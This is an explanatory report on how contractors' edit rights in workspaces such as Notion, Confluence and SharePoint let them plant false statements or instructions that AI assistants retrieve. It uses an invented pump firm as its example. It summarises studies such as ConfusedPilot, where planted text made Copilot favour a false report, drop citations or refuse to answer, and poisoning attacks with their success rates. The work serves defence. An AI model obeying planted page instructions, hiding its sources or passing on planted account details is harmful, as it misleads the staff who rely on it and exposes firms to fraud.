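# Contractor and third-party editing access to company workspaces, and the risk to AI tools that read them

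## How text on a company wiki reaches an AI assistant

A company workspace is a shared online store of pages, documents and databases in a product such as Notion, Confluence, SharePoint or Google Drive. Employees write most of the content, but companies also let contractors and third parties, such as suppliers and agencies, edit it. Since about 2023, these products have included AI assistants that answer questions or perform tasks using that content. Someone who can edit a page can therefore influence what the assistant tells other people, including people with far wider access to the company's money and records.

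Dunmore Pumps is an invented firm with 200 staff, 12 contractors and a wiki of 5,000 pages. Its software works in the way that Notion and Microsoft describe for their own products. One contractor is helping the finance department move to new software, so can edit the page about supplier payments, which sets out the approval steps and each supplier's bank details. The contractor cannot open the payroll files or the board papers, but the finance manager can open both. The finance manager asks the assistant how to pay a particular supplier.

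### From the page to the answer

Before anyone asks the assistant a question, software builds an index, which is a searchable copy of the wiki. Because pages can be long, the software first cuts them into passages. *Two years of vector search at Notion*, by Gondi, Liu and colleagues, describes a pipeline that splits each page into spans, converts each span into a vector, and stores the vector in a database along with details such as the authors and permissions. A vector here is a long list of numbers. A separate model, called an embedding model, computes it from the text so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. If each of Dunmore's pages is split into four passages, the index holds 20,000 vectors.

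Edits reach the index quickly. Notion's pipeline picks up changes to live pages in under a minute, and since 2025 it has reprocessed only the spans that changed. Microsoft says its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, indexes new files on shared SharePoint sites once a day but indexes changes to already indexed files immediately. A contractor can therefore get text to the assistant sooner by editing an existing page than by creating a new one.

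When the finance manager's question arrives, the assistant converts it into a vector too and looks for the passages closest to it. This step is retrieval. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|),

where q is the question's vector and p the passage's. A value near 1 means that the two lists point in almost the same direction, and a value near 0 means that they have little in common. Many systems, Copilot among them, match keywords as well. The software then drops whatever the person asking has no right to read. That check concerns the reader. The finance manager may read the supplier page, so its passages go through, whoever last changed them.

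The system then combines the best matches, perhaps ten of the 20,000, with the question and the developer's standing instructions in a single block of text, and the model writes its answer from that block. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a study of attacks on Copilot, describes the same sequence. If the contractor changed the supplier's account number yesterday, the finance manager gets the changed number today, stated as confidently as any other answer.

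Nobody has tampered with the model, and the question was innocent. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, treat this as the central problem of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the research name for retrieving passages and then answering from them. Of the 64 attack studies they reviewed, 42 focus mainly on putting bad content into the store before any search, but only 4 of the 56 defence studies concentrate on that stage. Much of the attack research also assumes the attacker can write to the store, which Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, call often unrealistic for private collections. That criticism is fair when the attacker is a stranger, but Dunmore's contractor has write access because the job requires it.

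A page can enter the model's input without being relevant to the question. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, built a simulated company with about 500,000 documents and put 500 questions to several search systems. Keyword search and vector search each fetched ten documents per question, and on average nine of the ten did not help answer it. This is partly because most questions had only one correct document, but fetching a fixed number still brings in a lot of unneeded text. *Refactoring internal documentation in Notion*, a practitioner's account of cleaning up a company wiki, reports that inaccurate snippets did harm even in little-used parts of the wiki, and that Notion had no archive function to keep old pages out of search results.

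### Prebuilt indexes and live search

In the sequence above, the software searches once and the model answers from the results. Newer systems let an agent do the searching. An agent is an assistant that can take actions, such as opening files, editing pages or sending messages. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Microsoft. The model can search the company's files with up to five versions of a query at a time, look for a phrase inside one document, or open a document and read up to 1,800 lines of it. It chooses what to do next after each step and must answer within fifteen rounds. On a benchmark of difficult questions from the StackExchange forums, the system scored 49.6% on finding the right document with its first choice, compared with 8.4% for a single search through the same search engine.

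That agent still depends on an index, but others work without a vector index. *Keyword search is all you need* (2026) describes an agent that runs keyword searches directly over a folder of files. Slack, the workplace messaging service, has an interface that lets outside applications search messages and files when a user asks, without keeping a copy. The AI Economy (2026) reports that Slack had changed its terms the year before to stop developers from indexing or permanently storing messages through its interface, which makes live search the obvious route for them.

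With live search, planted content, meaning text that someone puts in a workspace to mislead an assistant, can reach the agent without delay because the agent reads the current version of the page. An agent that opens a whole page also takes in lines far from the passage that matched the question, and running several searches gives a planted page more chances to appear. But an agent that reads more widely may also find the correct version of a fact. The agent that Sun and colleagues tested selected only two unhelpful documents per question, while the one-shot systems fetched nine. It was slow, taking up to ten minutes per question, and answered 60.6% of them correctly, compared with 68.8% for plain keyword search and 51.4% for vector search. These results give companies reason to keep using both methods.

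### One stream of text

The problems described so far require only that the contractor's text be false. A page can also contain a command addressed to the assistant, and such commands are hard to block because of how language models work.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and repeatedly computes which token is likely to come next. Dunmore's standing instructions, the finance manager's question and the wiki passages reach it as one sequence of tokens. According to *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), models have difficulty telling instructions from documents because every token passes through the same attention mechanism, which lets tokens affect one another's processing, and nothing built into that mechanism separates the two.

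Prompt injection is usually compared to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the database behind it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this comparison is falsely reassuring. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no such separation, and David C thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be eliminated in the same way.

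Developers label each part of the input to show whether it came from the developer, the user or a retrieved document, and they train models to respect the labels. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates labels and written warnings as useful practice that falls short of a hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained a classifier on a model's internal activity, using identical text inside different labels so that the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran it on a conversation that included some of the model's own reasoning. On average, the classifier gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with labels that wrongly marked everything as the user's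 words. The model was identifying the reasoning by how it sounded rather than by its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion of roles was lowest and 70% where it was highest. For the same reason, a sentence on a wiki page that reads like a request from the finance manager may carry some of the finance manager's authority.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) tries to build the distinction between instructions and documents into the model itself. A conventional model represents a given token by the same vector whether it appears in an instruction or in a document. ASIDE rotates the vectors of document tokens by a fixed amount, so that the two uses look different from the first layer onward. This reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 14.7% to 4.9% on one standard test, but only from 45% to 36%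 on a harder one.

There may be a limit to how far such work can go. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider the problem of telling, from a model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether it came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

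P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of representations differ. It is 0 when they are identical, which leaves nothing better than a coin toss, and 1 when they do not overlap at all. Words like "the" and "should" occur in instructions and documents alike, so at the level of single tokens some overlap is certain. For the deeper layers, where the model has mixed in the context, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not prove it. Their conclusion is also about guarantees. It gives no estimate of how often attacks succeed, and it does not cover systems in which a separate program outside the model decides what actions to allow.

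Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. The model obeys instructions in material it was only meant to read, and the attacker never types anything to the assistant. At Dunmore, the contractor would leave an instruction on the supplier page, and the finance manager's own question would bring it into the model's input. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when most people took it to mean a user misleading a chatbot directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first full statement of the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that retrieval "blurs the line" between data and instructions, and showed that text on a web page, even text invisible to the visitor, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat. They also noted that assistants reading a company's or a person's own documentation files were vulnerable to the same attack.

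### From answering to acting

Notion launched its assistant in November 2023 as a question-and-answer feature. Version 3.0 added agents in September 2025, and Schneier on Security's *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft* (2025) soon described how an attacker could use hidden instructions to steal data through them. When an assistant only answers questions, a person decides whether to act on the planted text. Dunmore's finance manager might notice that the account number looks odd. An agent told to pay the invoice could look up the details, fill in the payment form and email the supplier before anyone had read the page. David C judges the potential damage by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

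Notion says the risk is higher because its agents can read third-party content, access private information, connect to outside sources and complete tasks autonomously. It also says that its safeguards work in most situations but that no system offers perfect protection. According to Notion's *Custom Agents Sharing and Permissions*, a personal agent sees only what its user can see, but a Custom Agent, which a team sets up for a particular job, has its own permissions. People who use a Custom Agent can get information from pages they cannot open, and can change those pages if the agent has permission to edit them.

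These tools are now common in offices. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*, reported in January that Microsoft 365 Copilot had 15 million paid seats, out of 450 million commercial subscribers to Microsoft 365. Law (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats*, reported that the number had passed 30 million by the end of July, or roughly one subscriber in fifteen if the total had not changed. These figures count licences, so they don't show how often people use the tool or how many of the workspaces it reads have outside editors.

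A company in Dunmore's position can intervene at several points between the page and the assistant's answer. Vetting checks the contractor, and the supplier who sent them, before the contractor gets an account. Segregation keeps the pages that contractors can edit apart from the pages the assistant relies on. Permission review, also called access review, periodically checks whether each account still needs its rights, including the contractor's right to edit the supplier page after the software project has finished.

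## Who can edit: guests, members and anyone with a link

Before a company can limit what contractors add to the pages its AI assistant reads, it has to know which pages they can edit. A person's rights over a single page often depend on several settings, which different people may have chosen years apart.

### Edit rights

Edit rights are permission to add, reword or delete text on a page. Reading, commenting, sharing and administering are separate permissions. Notion's *Grant the right level of access with teamspaces and groups* lists five levels of access to a page, each including everything the level below allows.

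| Level | Read | Comment | Edit | Share with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access | No | No | No | No |
| Can view | Yes | No | No | No |
| Can comment | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Can edit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Databases have one more level, Can edit content, which lets a person edit the pages inside a database and fill in their fields, but not change how the database is organised. An assistant reads the text in those pages and fields, so someone with this level can mislead it as easily as someone with Can edit.

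Administering the workspace falls outside this scale. Workspace owners manage accounts and settings for the whole workspace, which contractors rarely need to do and planting text doesn't require. Full access matters more, because it lets the holder share the page with other people. If Dunmore's contractor had Full access to the supplier page and the workspace's settings allowed outside sharing, the contractor could let a colleague from the same agency edit it too.

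### Members, restricted members, guests and temporary members

The pages a person can reach depend largely on their account type. Notion's *Who's who in a workspace* describes four types that a contractor might hold.

- **Guests** are outsiders whom someone invites to particular pages. They also get the sub-pages, unless someone has restricted those. They cannot join groups or get access to the workspace as a whole.
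- **Members** are usually employees. They get most of their access through teamspaces, which are sections of the workspace for a department or project.
- **Restricted members** can use Notion's AI features and join groups, but can open only the teamspaces and pages to which someone has added them.
- **Temporary members** are consultants from Notion's own marketplace. An administrator lets them in for up to a year, and until then they have the same access as regular members.

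According to Notion's *Intro to teamspaces*, every Notion workspace has at least one default teamspace that includes all members, and any member can join an open teamspace without an invitation.

Notion's *Who should be a workspace member, and who should be a guest?* recommends guest accounts for outside freelancers and contractors who need only specific projects, but suggests that long-term contractors and agency partners may become members. Guest accounts are cheaper because companies on paid plans pay for each member. However, Notion recommends restricted membership for people who need its AI features or access to a whole teamspace.

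### How Dunmore's contractor gets 300 pages

Suppose Dunmore keeps its wiki in Notion, with 300 of the 5,000 pages in a Finance teamspace. The contractor's job involves the page about supplier payments and its four sub-pages. Two years ago the teamspace's owner set members' access to Can edit so that the accountants could correct one another's work. Pages in a teamspace inherit its permissions by default, so the supplier page got the same setting when someone created it last year. When the contractor arrived, the IT department chose a restricted membership because the work required Notion's AI features. The finance manager then added the contractor to the Finance teamspace.

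The contractor can now edit 300 pages, 60 times as many as the job requires. Restricted membership limits which teamspaces a person can enter, but not what they can do inside them. Notion treats members and restricted members as a single role within a teamspace, so it says a restricted member "can't have a lower level of access than a regular member". The teamspace owner, the IT department and the finance manager each made a sensible choice, but none of them decided to let an outsider edit all of the firm's finance pages.

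Suppose the finance manager notices, opens the supplier page's sharing menu and sets the contractor's own access to Can view. The contractor can still edit the page. When several rules apply to one person, Notion uses the most generous:

access = max(teamspace level, group level, personal level).

Here the teamspace gives Can edit and the personal setting gives Can view, so the result is Can edit. Notion's Enterprise plan allows custom permissions for groups within a teamspace, but these can only raise access above the default. Notion's instructions for giving restricted members less access are to lower the default for everyone, then restore the higher level to regular staff through a permission group.

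The number of pages the contractor can edit depends heavily on the type of account. In the table below, any member can edit the 500 pages in Dunmore's default teamspace and the 1,700 in its open teamspaces. The payroll files and board papers are in private teamspaces, so the contractor cannot reach them with any of these accounts.

| Contractor's account | Source of the access | Pages the contractor can edit |
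|---|---|---|
| Guest, invited to the supplier page | That page and its sub-pages | 5 |
| Restricted member, added to Finance | The Finance teamspace | 300 |
| Regular member, added to Finance | Finance, the default teamspace and the open teamspaces | 2,500 |
| Temporary member, added to Finance | The same as a regular member, until the account expires | 2,500 |

A contractor can also become a regular member without anyone intending it. Notion's *Manage members & guests* explains that a workspace can have an invitation link that makes anyone who clicks it a member, and that a workspace owner can let anyone with an email address at an approved domain join. A contractor could therefore join through a forwarded link, or by using a company email address if Dunmore provides one and has approved its own domain.

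Limits on guests can have the same effect. On the Enterprise plan, an owner can stop members from inviting guests to pages. Notion warns that anyone a member then invites to a page will automatically become a member, although the inviter can check this first by hovering over the name. If a workspace exceeds its plan's guest limit, a new person whose email address matches the organisation's domain also joins as a member automatically, according to Notion's *Sharing & permissions*.

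The contractor can affect an AI tool without having access to it. Restricted members cannot use a team's Custom Agents, but Notion says that both guests and restricted members can edit pages or databases in ways that trigger a Custom Agent someone else has set up. If Dunmore had an agent that ran whenever the supplier page changed, the contractor could start it by editing the page.

### Confluence, SharePoint and Google Drive

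Atlassian's Confluence groups pages into spaces. *What can guests see and do in Confluence?*, published by Atlassian, explains that an administrator assigns each guest to one space, where the guest can see everything except restricted pages. By default, guests can view and add pages, comment and attach files.

In Confluence, anyone with the "Add pages" permission can also edit every page in the space that has no restriction of its own, according to Atlassian's *Assign space permissions*, which describes the older permission settings. A Confluence guest can therefore edit most of a space from the start, while a Notion guest gets access only to the pages someone has invited them to. If Dunmore used Confluence and kept its finance pages in one space, a guest account would give the contractor roughly the same access as restricted membership in Notion.

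Although guests are limited to one space, they can also enter any space that the company has opened to anonymous visitors. Atlassian's *Assign space access to guests* warns administrators to keep guests out of default groups that give wider access. It also describes a setting that puts every new guest into the same default space. This saves work, but nobody chooses a space to suit each guest's job.

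Like Notion, Confluence combines the permissions a person gets from different sources. Atlassian's *Troubleshoot access problems at the space level* gives the example of an employee who is individually listed as a Viewer but can still edit because they belong to a marketing group with the Collaborator role.

Atlassian is replacing the older settings with four default roles: Admin, Manager, Collaborator and Viewer. Atlassian's *FAQ* says that people keep their existing permissions during a transition period. When it ends, anyone without a role, including guests, gets a fallback role chosen by the company. If that role is Collaborator, guests who could previously only read could gain edit rights. Administrators can avoid this by reviewing accounts without a role before the transition ends. Confluence makes guests easy to spot by labeling them wherever their names appear and, by default, emails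 a space's administrators when a guest gets access.

Microsoft SharePoint turns on external sharing for the whole organisation by default, though some new sites start with it off. Microsoft says a guest added as a site member can add, change and delete the site's files. Where the organisation's sharing setting differs from the site's, the stricter one applies. An administrator can therefore close a sensitive site to all outsiders, but the sharing setting does not reduce what a guest can do after becoming a site member.

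SharePoint's most open sharing setting, Anyone, is the default for an organisation. It lets staff create links that people can open without signing in. Microsoft notes that people can forward these links inside or outside the company, and that the company cannot track who has access or who has used that access. Microsoft's *Plan sharing and collaboration options in SharePoint and OneDrive* explains that administrators can choose whether links give view or edit permission by default, and can limit Anyone links to viewing.

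Google Drive also lets a file's owner give edit rights to anyone who has the link. Google says these people don't need to sign in, and those who don't will appear in the file as anonymous animals. Editors can also share the file and change other people's permissions unless the owner has turned this off, so the Editor role is closer to Notion's "Full access" than to its "Can edit". Files inherit their folder's permissions, and Google no longer allows a person to have less access to a file than to its folder. Sharing a folder so that a contractor can edit one document therefore lets the contractor edit every document in it, except those in subfolders with limited access.

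In March, Google's *Introducing guest accounts* (2026) announced a more controlled arrangement for business customers. By default, employees who can chat with outsiders can invite people who do not use Google Workspace, and each invitee gets a guest account under the company's security policies. Guests cannot create or own files in Drive, so they can't plant a new document there. But they can work on existing files when invited, and could change one that the assistant already uses.

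A guest account gives the company at least the editor's name. If a link allows editing without sign-in, the company may be unable to connect a change with a person, which weakens provenance, the record of who wrote or changed a piece of content. The company also cannot vet these editors by checking their backgrounds unless it knows who they are.

### The Scale AI documents

Scale AI, which uses contractors to prepare training material for AI developers, ran projects for Google, Meta and xAI through public Google Docs. In June 2025 the news site Business Insider reported that it had reviewed 85 of these documents, totalling thousands of pages (summarised in Ticong, 2025, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*). Anyone with the link could open the documents, even those marked confidential, and could edit some of them.

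The files Scale AI exposed included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google. They described weaknesses in its chatbot Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and how contractors should address them. Other files covered at least ten xAI projects, one of them with 700 prompts for improving a chatbot's conversation. Files for Meta included labelled audio clips for training chatbots to speak. Scale AI also exposed spreadsheets about its own contractors, which listed private email addresses beside labels such as "high quality" and "cheating". Contractors said that anyone with the link could edit some of these records.

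The contractors called the system "incredibly janky", and Ticong suggests that the company put speed ahead of security. Public links save time when many outside workers need the same instructions, because nobody has to create and manage an account for each worker. Scale AI said that it was investigating thoroughly and had disabled public sharing of documents from the systems it manages.

Business Insider found that a company handling confidential work for some of the largest AI developers had left working documents open to editing by people it could not identify. No resulting breach was reported, and the case did not involve an attack on an AI assistant. The contractors were following written instructions in shared files, much as an assistant at Dunmore would follow the approval steps on the supplier page. If a stranger had been able to edit one of those manuals, they could have changed the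 contractors' work without breaking in.

### Applications that write to the workspace

Software can also have edit rights. A connected application, such as a sales system that copies customer records into the wiki, usually works through a service account, which belongs to a program. Notion lets developers give each connection any combination of rights to read, update and insert content, and to read and insert comments. A connection that can only insert content can create new pages but not change existing ones.

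According to Notion's *Integrations support granular capabilities*, an integration also can never do more than the user who owns it, so it cannot update a page that its owner can only read. This limit would exclude very little if Dunmore's IT manager, who can edit nearly everything, installed the sales system's integration. Notion also automatically gave all content rights to integrations created before 15 December 2021, so an integration from that period may still be able to change pages even if its job is only to read them.

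Contractors may be able to use apps that the client company has installed. In Notion, guests cannot add connections, and restricted members cannot link other apps. In Confluence, however, Atlassian says that guests can interact with any third-party app enabled in a space or on a page they can open, unless the app's developer has blocked them. Atlassian leaves it to the customer to decide what guests should be able to reach through such an app. A list of who can edit a page is therefore incomplete without the apps that can edit it and the people who can control what those apps write.

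### Writing without edit rights

Some people who cannot edit any page can still add text that an assistant will read. Suppose Dunmore asks new suppliers to fill in an online form, and the answers go into a database that the assistant searches. A supplier cannot open the database or change another supplier's entry, but whatever they type into the form is added to it. Google Forms similarly records answers in a spreadsheet. Google advises giving edit access to the spreadsheet only to people who need to work with the answers. This protects the entries from later changes but does not restrict what respondents can submit.

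Support tickets are harder to classify, because one person writes the text and a different account stores it. A Dunmore customer might email the support desk about a faulty pump, and a connected application with permission to insert content might copy the message into a new wiki page. The customer has no account, so they won't appear in any permission setting for people. Notion's *Security best practices for Agent connections* explains that Custom Agents can connect to email, calendars, Slack and servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking AI systems to outside tools. An agent with such a connection can read a stranger's message even if it is never copied into the wiki.

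People who cannot edit a page may still be able to leave text on it as comments. In Notion, a person with "Can comment" access can comment on a page but not change it, and Confluence's older settings had a separate permission for commenting. Under Confluence's new roles, Atlassian defines a Viewer as someone who views and comments on content. A company that makes its contractors Viewers, thinking they can only read, still lets them leave comments on any page they can open. Whether an AI assistant sees those comments depends on how the company has connected it. Notion connections need a separate permission to read comments, so a developer can leave comments out.

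Some products require edit rights to upload a file, and others don't. In Confluence's older system, people can attach files only while editing a page, so they need permission to edit it. Microsoft says its file request feature works with folder links that let people view and upload files but not edit them. An outsider with such a link could add a document to a folder that the assistant searches, but couldn't change the documents already there.

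People who use these routes can usually add text but not replace it. This restriction matters most when the planted text is a false statement. If a supplier entered a wrong account number in a form, the correct one would still be on Dunmore's supplier page, and the assistant might retrieve either or both. The contractor has edit rights and could delete the correct number, leaving the assistant with only the false one. A planted instruction to the assistant doesn't need to replace anything, so it could work from a form, a ticket or a comment as long as the assistant retrieved it.

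## Planted instructions and false statements

Dunmore's contractor could mislead the assistant with two kinds of text. The first is a planted instruction, such as one to ignore every other page about a supplier, which works only if the model treats text on a wiki page as a command. The second is a planted false statement, such as a changed account number. This can mislead the finance manager even if the model follows no planted commands, because the developer intended the assistant to repeat the page's contents.

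A false account number affects only questions about that supplier, while an instruction can affect anything the assistant does while the page is in its input. If the assistant is an agent, that could include sending private data to an outsider. But a colleague who reads the page closely may notice a sentence addressed to an AI, whereas a wrong account number looks much like a right one.

Planting instructions or false statements in a workspace is different from poisoning training data, although researchers use the word "poisoning" for both. In training-data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the examples from which a developer builds a model. This changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output, so the fault is present wherever the model is used. Planted text leaves the weights unchanged, which RoyChowdhury and colleagues point out makes the attack easier to carry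 out and harder to trace. In *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) class misleading documents as "corpus poisoning" and documents containing commands as "prompt injection". They separate both from training-time backdoors, in which an attacker trains the model to behave in a particular way when a chosen trigger appears.

### ConfusedPilot

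Zenity Labs' *RAG Poisoning* describes an early demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot that needed only one shared file. In the demonstration, an invented employee wrote a document naming a false successor to Microsoft's chief executive and shared it with a colleague. The colleague never opened it, but Copilot gave the false name when asked. Copilot also linked to the file, which showed who had written it. The company's other files probably didn't cover the subject, so no genuine document contradicted the false one.

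ConfusedPilot, a 2024 study by RoyChowdhury and colleagues, tested what happens when an untrusted employee plants a false document in a company workspace. The attacker can store a document in SharePoint and share it with other staff, but cannot tamper with Copilot or with anyone's questions. The researchers invented a company in which a regional manager's report shows sales of fleece jackets rising and recommends expansion. A saleswoman then shares a false report saying that sales have fallen and the company will close its operations in the region. The sales director asks Copilot about jacket sales.

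The false report alone failed because Copilot presented both versions and linked to both documents, so the director would probably have become suspicious and found out who wrote the false one. The researchers then added short pieces of text to the false report. They asked Copilot the same question repeatedly to measure how long its answer took to change.

| Text added to the false report | Copilot's answer | Delay with 100 genuine documents and 1 malicious | Delay with 500 genuine documents and 50 malicious |
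|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both versions, with links | Not timed | Not timed |
| A claim to take priority over other documents | Only the false version, with a link | 74 seconds | 406 seconds |
| A request not to cite the document | Only the false version, with no link | 213 seconds | 687 seconds |
| A notice that the content is confidential | A refusal to answer | 284 seconds | 712 seconds |

In the worked example, the researchers added each of these texts to the previous ones, so the report that removed the link also included the claim to priority. The claim worked at the beginning, middle or end of the report. The confidentiality notice blocked both the genuine report and the false one, so a junior employee could stop an executive from getting any answer on the subject.

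The researchers attribute the longer delays to the larger number of documents Copilot had to process. They also tested an attacker who could open only half of the 500 genuine documents. With five malicious documents, this attacker still changed the answer, but it took 587 seconds instead of 336. These timings date from 2024. Copilot now indexes new files on shared sites only once a day, so a new document could take much longer to have an effect.

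Copilot kept using the false report for about 42 seconds after it was deleted, because it was reading an indexed copy. During that time, the link in its answer was broken. When the attacker removed the false figures but left the document in place, Copilot continued to use them for about 74 seconds.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues showed that these attacks were possible against a commercial product, but they did not measure how often the attacks work. They list ten pieces of text that they tried, but give no success rate for any of them across many questions or wordings. The false report that they later deleted made no claim to priority, yet Copilot's answer left out the genuine report. They do not explain why this happened here and not in the failed attempt.

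The failed attempt is also less reassuring for Dunmore than it looks. Copilot showed the director both versions because the saleswoman could not change her manager's report, so both still existed. Dunmore's contractor, however, can delete the correct account number.

### How false content outlives its source

Forty-two seconds is a short time, but a false answer can last longer if someone copies it. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe an employee who unknowingly saves a false answer from Copilot in a new document. The attacker can then delete the original document, and Copilot may use the employee's document to answer the next person. If the original also contained an instruction to leave out sources, the employee's copy has no link back to it. The researchers report successfully combining the claim to priority with a later deletion.

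Copilot can also create the copy itself. For about 39 seconds after the attacker removed the false figures from the report, Copilot could still put them into a new document. It could not do this once the attacker deleted the whole report.

Suppose Dunmore's contractor changes the supplier's account number on Monday. By Friday, three colleagues have asked the assistant for it and saved the answer, one in a month-end checklist, one in a project note and one in a handover page. The finance manager then spots the error and corrects the supplier page, but the other three pages still have the wrong number. Their edit histories list employees nobody has reason to suspect, with no mention of the contractor.

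*RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates a similar loop on the public web. A model answers a question from a set of references, the researchers remove the citations and have the answer expanded into an article, and the article joins or replaces the references for the next round. Agents that save notes for later use can create the loop without help from staff. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) found that a false entry in an agent's memory keeps corrupting later answers. Ranking entries by relevance or recency does not help, because a false date is as relevant and recent as the true one.

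### The two conditions for success

Planted text can affect an answer only if the search finds it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that each planted passage should meet.

- **Retrieval.** The passage must be among the few that the software selects for the question.
- **Generation.** The passage must lead the model to give the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues require it to do so when it is the only passage in the input, because it is then more likely to succeed alongside others.

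The conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question will match it very closely but gives the model no answer to copy. Zou and colleagues built each passage from two parts, one for each condition. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, they planted five passages per question among about 2.7 million genuine ones. The model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions, although the attacker could neither see the genuine passages nor try out the system. Zou and colleagues mention a company insider as one possible attacker.

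The number of planted passages strongly affects whether an attack works. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved passages include more planted ones than correct ones. In later tests on other models and smaller collections, which allowed it one planted passage per question, its success rate was between 22% and 46%. Dunmore's three copied pages would likewise make the wrong account number outnumber the correct one, without further work by the contractor.

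The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of two probabilities:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(success | retrieved),

where the last term is the chance of success once the passage is in the model's input. Zhang and colleagues measured both in their experiments on public web pages. In one system, the planted text reached the agent in 60.6% of runs, and the agent repeated it in 50.6% of those, which gives 30.7% overall. Headline figures often report only the second probability.

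Editing an existing page makes retrieval much easier. Dunmore's supplier page is already the best match for questions about paying that supplier, so the contractor doesn't have to do anything to get it retrieved.

### False updates

In ConfusedPilot, a false report lost its advantage when Copilot displayed the true one beside it. Several newer attacks mention the true answer and explain it away. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) allowed the attacker one new document per question and wrote each document as news of a change. The documents contained no commands to the model. Each acknowledged the accepted answer, described invented events that had made it obsolete, and credited the new answer to several authorities.

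The models gave the false answer in 86–91% of cases on Natural Questions; 74–80% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one source; and 61–63% on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions. Planted documents could change answers without ranking first. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's document ranked first far more often than ToxicRAG's but changed far fewer answers.

These rates come from conditions unusually favourable to the attacker. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed at most 127 genuine passages alongside 100 planted ones, so almost half of what the models read was planted. For MS MARCO they indexed 9,139 genuine passages, which is closer to Dunmore's 20,000. Success was lowest there, although the questions also differed. The four models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and each figure comes from a single run.

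Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, tested larger models with one planted passage of up to 100 words per question, and compared several ways of wording it. Their threat model includes insiders and third parties who contribute to company knowledge bases. The ranges below cover the same three sets of questions.

| Wording of the planted passage | Success against GPT-5.2 | Success against GPT-5.5 |
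|---|---|---|
| States the false answer plainly | 40–66% | 30–46% |
| Resembles an instruction | 91–99% | 53–57% |
| Presents the false answer as an update | 80–91% | 69–91% |
| Names the correct answer and denies it | 62–77% | 31–44% |

GPT-5.5 followed the instruction-style passages much less often than GPT-5.2, but it accepted false updates almost as often. A model can therefore get better at resisting planted instructions and still be vulnerable to false statements.

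Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the response, so a response that gave both the true and the false answer would count. By that measure, the false sales report that failed in ConfusedPilot would have succeeded. Some of the percentages may therefore include responses that would have made a careful reader suspicious.

### Facts that a model cannot check

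The benchmarks above use questions about public facts, some of which a model will have learned in training, whereas it has never learned the bank details of Dunmore's supplier. Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, studied how much this prior knowledge matters, using AI agents that look for ways to exploit software flaws. They gave each agent a write-up containing a false claim and recorded whether its plan relied on that claim.

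Agents rejected false claims that they could test against the code in front of them. When the code didn't show whether a claim was true, the result depended on what the model knew. Park and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 with false claims about 11 real vulnerabilities. The model rejected the claims about three well-documented ones but accepted seven of the eight about vulnerabilities disclosed after its training data ended. It rejected the eighth, about the database Redis, using specific knowledge of the software. An earlier model had accepted that claim.

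Park and colleagues assigned some of these cases to categories partly based on the results, so their scheme describes the pattern better than it predicts new cases. The pattern still makes sense for a company wiki, because an assistant has no independent knowledge of an account number, an approval limit or who signs off invoices. Unless it also retrieves an old invoice or a contract with the correct details, it cannot check the planted ones. Tests that use public facts therefore probably understate how readily an assistant would accept false internal ones.

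*Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested false statements planted in a working database of 42 million entries describing a company's software, which AI agents query to answer questions about the code. The researchers added three false entries recording a security check that did not exist, then asked nine models whether the code was protected against a common attack. In all 269 valid trials, the models accepted that it was. Six of those answers, all from Claude Sonnet 4.6, included reservations, but the researchers counted them as acceptance because they still concluded that the code was protected.

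Acceptance depended heavily on the question. When the researchers asked three of the models to analyse the code's security in general, acceptance fell to 3%, 7% and 55%. The finance manager's request for an account number is closer to the direct question. The quality of the planted entries also mattered. None of the three models accepted entries with suspicious names, and the models accepted entries recommending obviously insecure code in no more than 20% of trials.

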